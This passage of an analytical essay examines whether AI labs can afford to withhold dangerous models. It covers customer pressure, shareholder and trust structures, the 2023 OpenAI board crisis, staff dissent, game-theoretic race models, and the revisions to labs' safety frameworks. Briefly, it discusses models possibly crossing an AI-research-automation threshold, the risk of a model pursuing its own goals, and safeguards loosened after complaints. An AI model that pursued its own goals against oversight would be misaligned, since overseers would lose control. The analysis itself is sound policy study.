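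Growth then slowed to 45% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz thinks the likely reasons include disappointment with several of Anthropic's Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Customers can compare a lab's products only with what rivals sell, not with the models the lab is holding back. Holding back a model therefore loses a lab little business while its older models are still among the best on the market, but the losses grow quickly once a rival sells something better.

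Customers also press for looser safeguards. In September, Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos after complaints about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic said the safeguards would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. Better classifiers could explain some of this reduction without any loss of safety. But when a lab releases a model with its dangerous abilities restricted, as Anthropic did with Fable, those restrictions are all that remains of the hold, and complaints like these weaken them. At about the same time, OpenAI instead warned customers that Astra's safeguards might block some legitimate work.

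Large customers can protect themselves by using several suppliers. The Pentagon announced in June that it would no longer depend on a single AI provider (Fortune, 2026). A customer that already uses two labs can shift its work within days if one of them falls behind.

### What shareholders can force

Shareholders in an American company elect its directors but do not run it. Even in an ordinary corporation, courts rarely overturn a decision that directors made in good faith and on good information, and a board could easily argue that a catastrophe would be bad for shareholders too. Anthropic's directors have more freedom because the company is a public benefit corporation. They have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly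 for humanity's long-term benefit.

Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, shareholders can sue if they think the directors got this balance wrong. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's first closing price, $2 million was about 20,600 shares, so any sizeable fund could sue. Winning would be hard, because a court would uphold the decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and chose something a sensible person could approve. A shareholder who thought Anthropic was releasing a model too early could also sue, and would find it just as hard to win, but members of the public who own no shares cannot bring this kind of suit.

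Voting would not help investors force a release either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Investors who bought shares in November cannot elect a director without the founders' support. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

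These arrangements protect a hold from outside investors, but less so from Anthropic's own management. Sharma points out that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether risk assessments and release plans are adequate. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose similar risks anyway. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

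Outside shareholders could hardly defend the trust. To enforce its terms in court, an investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep them until the case ends. Most delays in releasing a system would be over before such a case began.

Anthropic warned investors that it assesses each model before release and may delay it, restrict access or withhold it from general use. It also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of damage too large for the whole insurance industry to cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Shareholders who bought after these warnings would struggle to claim that a decision to hold back a model surprised them.

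Anthropic's public purpose and its talk of a slowdown did not put investors off. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this purpose could lead some investors to value the shares less. The same month, days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic said the world might benefit from a slowdown if its peers around the world agreed to one, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Yet on the first day of trading in November, the shares closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

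Investors may expect Anthropic to make little use of its right to wait. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to pay for safety. The prospectus presents slowing frontier AI development as a job for the whole industry, and it warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use its AI to build better AI. Someone who bought shares on that basis might tolerate a three-month hold but sell during a two-year one.

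Shareholders' real power is to sell their shares, which can push the price down. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money for the next generation of computers, and it cuts the pay of employees who own shares. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. The value of most of their holdings therefore still depended on the price after that day.

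### The OpenAI board crisis

In November 2023, OpenAI's investors and staff together opposed its board. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, and its directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. OpenAI had warned investors that it might never make a profit.

On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors supported the decision, including the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

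Nobody seriously disputed that the board had the authority to remove Altman. But Microsoft offered him a job leading a new AI laboratory and said it would hire any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

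Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, later wrote in The Economist that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. The crisis partly supports their claim, since the board had all the legal power it needed and still lost. But the board was not trying to hold back a model. A law firm that investigated for the new board found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not worries about product safety or the pace of development.

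Employees would also find a delayed model much easier to accept than the loss of their chief executive. The directors gave almost no public explanation in 2023, so staff had little reason to take their side. A board that could show its staff alarming test results would have a better chance of winning their support, especially if many employees were already worried. The threat to leave was credible only because Microsoft could offer the whole workforce jobs and computing power. Employees who wanted a dangerous model released sooner would need similar offers to make the same threat, and some would get them because rivals compete hard for researchers.

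In October 2025, OpenAI's main business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the Foundation can also stop a release, whereas Anthropic's trust has no such direct power over a model. But OpenAI's 2023 board also had ample formal power, so the committee's authority will depend on whether OpenAI's staff would accept its decision.

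### Staff who want to wait

By 2026, many employees were pressing their companies to slow down. Axios reported in July that more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The petition urged the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared an AI that rapidly improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

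The petition puts little pressure on any single lab to hold back a system. The signatories accepted that "intense competitive pressure" prevents a lab from slowing alone, and they did not threaten to resign. Altman said OpenAI helped write the text. Management could therefore support the petition without changing any release dates. However, a public demand from 1,200 employees makes it harder for a lab to claim that only outsiders are worried.

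Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter saying that "the world is in peril", according to The State of AI. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Rosenbacke and colleagues, who discuss Coxon's departure, also cite Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic to lead tests of its alignment work. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

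Two months later, the employees who spoke to Mills were worried about particular unreleased models. Many no longer believed that these could be released safely, and several thought that executives had lost touch with how serious the dangers were. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. The sources were anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many of their colleagues agree. But more than two dozen people took a professional risk by speaking, which is better evidence of real concern than signing a petition that management supports.

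Staff have sometimes forced a company to give up business. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. The contract was worth little to Google, though, while holding back a leading model could cost a lab billions of dollars a quarter.

Owning shares can also discourage staff from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. An employee today may still hesitate to say in public that the company's most valuable product should stay off the market. An employee who resigns in protest leaves the lab with one fewer cautious person and may take knowledge to a rival.

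The 2023 letter succeeded because nearly all the employees signed it and had jobs available elsewhere. No group of employees has yet made a comparable threat to make a lab hold back a system. A few dozen irreplaceable researchers might well succeed if they did, because losing them could reduce the lab's lead more than the delay would.

### Income from restricted access

A lab can earn some revenue from a system it is holding back by selling it to selected customers. According to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (Askayo, 2026), Anthropic extended Project Glasswing, its programme for Mythos Preview, in June 2026. It added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, to the roughly 40 already taking part.

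It is unclear how much these organisations pay. To replace the $7.6 billion that a three-month hold costs in the example, each of the roughly 190 organisations would have to spend $40 million over that period. Amazon or Microsoft might spend that much, but a water company would not. Restricted access can therefore offset some of the cost of a hold, but not most of it. A lab that adds partners to earn more also gives more people the chance to leak or distil the system.

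The lab can charge extra for a rare capability only until competitors match it. Anthropic said in June that many other companies might have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

### Restraint as a way to recruit

Amodei argues that restraint helps a lab compete for staff. He says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of one of its responsible practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the leading company.

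The evidence is mostly his own account. He gives no figures for how many recruits would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and he has an interest in presenting caution as good business. People may also join Anthropic because it is successful and its shares have risen. He is more convincing when he says Anthropic has given up revenue for its principles, because it restricted Mythos Preview and refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

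Employees who chose a lab for its caution are also more likely to object, speak to journalists or leave if it abandons that caution, an effect Amodei does not mention. Coxon and Mrinank Sharma both left the lab that has done most to attract people like them. A lab with many such employees would find it harder to end a hold early for commercial reasons, because it could lose the staff it needs to build its next system.

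## When restraint pays although a rival may not restrain itself

The fifth premise of the case against holds is that holding is not worthwhile if rivals do not hold. A hold of a few months can cost a leading lab billions of dollars, and much of that money is wasted if a rival releases the same capability anyway. The heads of two leading labs have come close to accepting this premise. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) infer from this exchange that each firm would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did too.

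### A dilemma that depends on the danger

In July, Axios described the labs' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the labs face such a dilemma only if the danger is small.

In the essay's model, each of two rivals either builds a very powerful AI or refrains. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first. The winner's AI either works safely or causes a disaster that ruins both. Suppose a lab gets 1 if it wins safely, −1 if its rival wins safely, −9 if there is a disaster and 0 if neither builds. One lab's average payoffs are then as follows.

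| This lab | Its rival | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains | Refrains | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Refrains | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Refrains | Builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Builds | Builds | −0.45 | −1.80 |

At 5%, the lab does better by building, whatever its rival does. At 20%, it does better by matching its rival's choice to build or refrain. Game theorists call the second case a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. Two sides that trust each other can both refrain, and neither then has a reason to start building.

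If W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster, the switch from racing to restraint happens when the chance of disaster reaches W/(W + D), which is 10% here. This threshold rises with the value of winning but doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose. One reader of the essay pointed out that superintelligence might save a decision-maker from dying of old age. Someone who thinks winning is as good as disaster is bad would race until the chance of disaster reached 50%.

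In both columns, a lab that refrains while its rival builds gets the worst result. But the model lets each lab choose only once, whereas real labs watch one another for months and can change course.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so cutting safety makes a team more likely to win. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes the enmity between teams, e. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

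The chance of disaster depends on how many teams there are and what they know. The figures below follow from the paper's formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so has less to lose by cutting safety. But extra teams reduce the danger if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

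Knowing a rival's capability is harmful in this model because a leader that discovers a close rival cuts its safety level to stay in front. This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck affect who wins. Rivals that learn about each other may then find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and compete more. The reduction in competition outweighs the increase unless even a small lead nearly guarantees victory. It is therefore usually safer for everyone's capability to be public than for each side to know only its own.

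### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In these models the rivals choose only once, so nobody can slow down, see whether the other side follows and then decide what to do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change their speed of development at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research and society's preparations raise a safety threshold at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits, and the risk typically grows with the distance from the threshold.

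Until then, if the firms' capabilities are A₁ and A₂, the first firm earns profit at the rate

e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at the smaller rate β with its rival's. The firms discount future profits at rate r.

A firm restrains itself by pacing, meaning it develops at speed g so that its capability stays level with safety. Slowing from full speed to g costs a firm (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival also slows to g, the firm regains (1 − g)β, because the rival's progress reduces the firm's profit less quickly. Joint restraint therefore costs each firm only (1 − g)(α − β).

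Fudenberg and Koh compare these costs with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a race from the safety threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing hazard. The comparison shows which behaviour can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone. The last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | Possible equilibrium | In the example |
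|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint restraint | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or restraint | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Restraint, but not racing in all circumstances | Above 1.0 |

Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the safety threshold benefits from slowing down for a while even if its rival always races, because the danger it avoids outweighs the growth it loses. This is the model's clearest case against the fifth premise. But the benefit lasts only while the leader is ahead, because once the rival has caught up and passed the threshold, the danger depends on the rival's system and the leader can no longer reduce it by holding back.

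### Why a leader races when restraint is possible

Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, between the two cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with r = 3, in which the leader is exactly at the safety threshold and has a small lead of 0.1. With time measured in years, the leader's expected profits are worth 0.3448 times its initial yearly profit if it races at once. If it keeps pace with safety while its rival keeps racing, it is safe for a short time but loses its lead. Both firms then race from the same position, and the leader gets only 0.3396. The leader therefore prefers to race against a rival that always races.

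The difference is only 1.5%. If the rival caught up and then also kept pace with safety, the leader would get about 0.370, which is 7% more than from racing. On these numbers, a leader should slow down even if its rival will probably refuse to join in, as long as it sees at least a 17% chance that the rival will. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the leader can resume racing as soon as it learns that the rival will not join in.

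Restraint is a much worse choice for a leader with a large lead. If the lead were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the leader would do slightly better by racing even if the rival were certain to show restraint later, because the leader would have to give up too much before the rival caught up. A leader may also keep racing if capability is already far above the safety threshold, since safety would take too long to catch up.

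Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. At g = 0.9, the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The effective hazard also changes with g, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the overall effect never favours racing. They treat g as fixed, but a real lab could raise it by sharing what its safety researchers learn during a hold. Patience also favours restraint, because a race becomes more dangerous as it goes on, so a lab that urgently needs money has a stronger reason to race.

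Between the cutoffs, the theory does not predict which equilibrium the firms will reach. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on how people choose. Participants played in pairs, repeatedly choosing between safe development, which moved a player one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved a player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

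Neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor players' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose unsafe development. Players were much more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, and those who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These two patterns come from exploratory analysis, not preregistered hypotheses, and a player's setback did not harm the opponent as an AI disaster would. Still, if the people who run AI labs behave similarly, visible restraint by the leading lab could encourage restraint in others, while a rival that feels left behind may keep racing however great the danger.

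### Models that rivals cannot see

In the basic model, each firm always knows how capable the other is. Real labs keep new models internal for months, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. The rival learns of the capability only at deployment. A firm that breaks mutual restraint can therefore race in secret for the length of the lag, and it has built a lead of (1 − g)L by the time its rival notices and deploys a response.

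If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, restraint fails however short the lag is. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, restraint can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs, restraint survives only if the lag is short enough, provided the hazard itself never reaches the upper cutoff. At every lag, it remains an equilibrium for both firms to race.

The paper gives an equation for the longest lag at which restraint can last, but no numerical example. With the values used above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the limit is about 0.61 units of time. With a lag that long, a firm that cheated would raise its profit by about 84%, compared with continued restraint, before its rival's response reached the market. At a hazard of 0.7, the limit is about 0.20 units and the gain about 22%. The closer the hazard is to the lower cutoff, the sooner firms need to see what their rivals are doing.

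This is a serious problem for a lab that holds back a system in secret, because the hold lengthens the lag. Rivals that don't know about the system can't tell whether the lab is restraining itself or racing ahead, and if they discover the system later, they have reason to suspect that the lab was racing. A secret hold can therefore weaken the trust that mutual restraint requires, even if the lab's motives are good. Anthropic avoided much of this problem with Mythos Preview by announcing the model and publishing its test results while restricting access.

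Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by letting evaluators from an outside organisation such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) work inside the lab. Evaluators could report how capable a system is without revealing how the lab built it. This would limit the leaks that shorten a lead, although knowing how capable the system is may itself encourage rivals to try harder. Armstrong and colleagues, whose model favours labs knowing less about each other's progress, also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

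More transparency can do harm when firms barely trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, and each firm fears that its rival may be of a type that never stops. The danger in the paper's example is high enough that even a little trust can matter. Suppose each firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop:

- If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, both firms may stop at once, because waiting for confirmation is too dangerous.
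- If the news takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to wait until it knows the other has stopped. Neither goes first, and the race ends in disaster.
- If the news takes less than about 0.56 units, it pays to stop first, because a willing rival will soon follow.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore end restraint, even though a larger improvement would support it. The result applies to permanent stops, so it is less relevant to a lab that can end its hold at any time.

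### More rivals, unequal stakes and disputed danger

A leading lab has more than one rival. *Racing to Ruin* extends its argument for stopping to any number of firms, provided each immediately sees when another stops. Without such monitoring, each additional firm makes trust harder. If a lab has four rivals and each is 80% likely to follow its example, the chance that all four do is only 41%, assuming they decide independently.

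*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each spends a larger share on speed. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Sharing the risk is therefore not enough to make a firm cautious if stopping would not prevent the disaster. But the model also implies that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly and safely, its competitors should respond by slowing down too, which gives a firm a reason to restrain itself first.

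Disasters may also harm the public without ruining the labs. Fudenberg and Koh count only disasters that end both firms' profits, and note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the wider losses. Restraint is harder when some disasters spare the firms' profits. If the constant hazard were 0.9 but half of all disasters left those profits intact, the firms would act as if the hazard were 0.45. That is below the lower cutoff, so joint restraint would fail. Legal liability could restore some of the incentive by making labs pay for harm to others.

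*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can each race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to maximise safety. When one country is stronger, its best choice is sometimes to pause even though the weaker one races. In these cases, the leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the weaker country races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

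Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is greatest when the two sides are nearly level, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's example a small lead makes restraint easier. The results probably differ because Roussel and colleagues model a race that one side wins, so a little extra speed can decide it when rivals are level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the race has no end, and a firm with a small lead gives up little by letting its rival catch up. That is closer to the situation of labs that expect to sell ever better AI systems for years. A lab that expects the first superintelligence to decide the competition has more reason to fear a close rival.

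The least realistic assumption is that everyone knows the hazard. Suppose one lab in the payoff table thinks the chance of disaster is 20% and the other thinks it is 5%. The more optimistic lab will build whatever its rival does. The worried lab, knowing this, will build too, since it expects −1.80 from building and −2.60 from refraining. One optimistic lab can therefore start a race that a cautious lab would rather avoid. While holding back a system, a lab could narrow such disagreements by publishing what it learns about the system's dangers, if its rivals believe the results.

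Models with other assumptions can reach less hopeful conclusions. RAND's mathematical model of the race to AGI weighs the benefits of moving first against dangers such as uncontrolled AI and war between great powers, and suggests that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. No one has measured the hazard, so these models cannot show whether today's labs should quit the race unilaterally, should quit it together, or each have reason to continue.

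### Holding back a release without slowing down

In Fudenberg and Koh's basic model, a firm that restrains itself develops more slowly but keeps earning money from everything it has built. By contrast, a lab that only holds back a release may keep developing at full speed, but it earns little or nothing from the finished system.

Restraining itself first is less risky for a lab if it holds back one system while training the next. The leader in the example loses its whole lead by slowing down for a rival that never does the same. A lab that keeps training can stay ahead, and it can release the held system soon after a rival releases something similar. If its restraint fails, its main loss is the sales it missed in the meantime. But this kind of hold also gives rivals less reason to restrain themselves, because the leader is still pulling away.

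Whether restraint pays also depends on where the danger comes from. In *Racing to Ruin*, disasters come from developing the technology, not using it, so holding back only the release would prevent none of them. In the model with hidden systems, only deployed systems are dangerous, which ignores theft and accidents inside the lab. A real lab faces both kinds of danger, and holding back a system mainly reduces the danger from public use.

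Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models also assume that only the most capable system creates danger, so a follower adds none until it overtakes the leader. For a lab that fears misuse, a follower can be dangerous as soon as it matches the system being held back. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when countries deploy risky technologies, comes closer to this situation. In that model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country behind is not very capable, the country behind does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. The leader can then wait until its rival is about to catch up.

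## What labs have promised, and whether the promises bind

The first lab to hold back needs its rivals to believe it will continue, or they have little reason to follow. Labs make promises about holding back in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards, delays or stops. The last premise of the argument against holding back is that a lab can change its promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

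### Five frameworks

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with policies that the other four labs published in 2025. Labs revise these documents often, so newer versions may differ.

| Lab | What triggers action | What stops if safeguards are inadequate | Who decides | Who checks | If a competitor goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Development and release, but only in two competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, sometimes outside reviewers | The duty to delay may not apply |
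| OpenAI | "High" or "critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Release at "high", development at "critical" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | A board committee, sometimes outside testers | OpenAI may loosen safeguards, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind | Set levels of ability in weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | Release, and for AI research also large-scale internal use | Internal review bodies | Mostly the same bodies | Adoption may depend on other labs |
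| Meta | Ability to enable catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attacks | Release at "high", development at "critical" | Senior leaders | Internal reviewers and some outside experts | Only what the model "uniquely" enables counts |
| xAI | Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge and dishonesty | Release | Designated staff | Mostly xAI itself | No specific clause |

OpenAI applied its framework in August 2026, when it restricted internal work on the Astra model. At all five companies, the company's own leaders or staff make the decision, and no outside evaluator can stop a release.

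### What a rival's behaviour changes

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to loosen its safeguards if another developer has a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this is the case. It must also publicly announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

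Google DeepMind's exception is broader. The company argues that some safeguards do little good unless the whole field adopts them, and says that whether it adopts them may depend on what others do. Meta built its exception into its thresholds. If attackers can get the same help from another company's model, Meta's model does not "uniquely" enable the attack and is less likely to meet the threshold.

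In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to wait in only two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
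- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make this argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither duty applies when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when holding back is hardest. Anthropic has said it would still strongly consider waiting in that case. If it goes ahead partly because other companies' systems pose similar risks anyway, and the industry-wide risk is high, it has to publish an analysis of its competitors and describe what it did to encourage regulation.

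The burden of proof also differs between the two companies. OpenAI must confirm what a rival has done before loosening its safeguards, so they stay in place while it is unsure. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, which it will often lack because labs keep their best systems secret for months. Without that evidence, it is free to proceed.

The best argument for competitor clauses is that a lab that stops alone loses money, influence and access to the most capable models for its safety research, while the dangerous capability reaches the public anyway. Anthropic adds that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A conditional promise may also be more believable than an absolute one, because rivals know that a lab would be tempted to break an absolute promise when it became hard to keep. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint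 can last because each firm expects that if it races, the other will too. A lab that publishes its conditions tells rivals what they would gain by being careful.

The main objection is that every lab can cite the others to justify its own release. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five labs each release a system with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6%, and it would be zero if all five held back. If only one lab holds back, the risk falls to 7.8%, so each lab can truthfully say that its own release adds less than two percentage points.

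One careless developer is also enough to trigger such a clause. OpenAI has to remain more protective than the developer it cites, but that is easy if the developer has published a model's weights and users can remove the safeguards. The only real limit is then OpenAI's promise not to raise the overall risk meaningfully, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has kept that promise. These clauses make most sense for a capability that is already freely available. They are much harder to justify when a lab only expects a rival to go ahead, since that rival may be watching the lab and reasoning the same way.

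### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, from May 2025, still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable.

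Anthropic had already widened the exceptions to its policy. The 2023 version allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe through reckless AI development. In October 2024 Anthropic added cases where any leading developer had passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own requirements, because doing so would add little to the risk, but it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the American government to regulate.

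On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the industry as a whole should do. Its own plans include a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as targets to grade itself against rather than hard commitments. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anthropic moved the requirement to show that risk is low in absolute terms to its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

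Anthropic justified the change by arguing that it would be dangerous for one developer to pause while careless ones continue. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but says it wanted to prepare for it.

The change also came as the old promise was getting harder to keep. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but said this judgement was more subjective than it would like. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote the policy to escape that duty, but a rival would be right to consider it when deciding whether to trust the next promise.

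*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a member of Anthropic's staff, argues that outsiders had misread the earlier versions. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made commitments it couldn't back out of. Anthropic benefited from that impression, because a reputation for firm commitments helps it recruit staff and influence policy.

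Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes weakened the policy. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. Other changes strengthened outside control. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to demand an external review of a risk report, and the reviewers need its approval.

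The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it could end a promised hold on the day it announced the change. It could not do this quietly, because it publishes a list of changes, and that publicity may be the policy's main protection.

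### A test of the new policy

The threshold for a highly capable model is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps double the pace of progress, so that capabilities improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, an evaluation organisation, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

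On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card saying, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this later judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. The safety decision came out because Anthropic had a duty to keep investors informed, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

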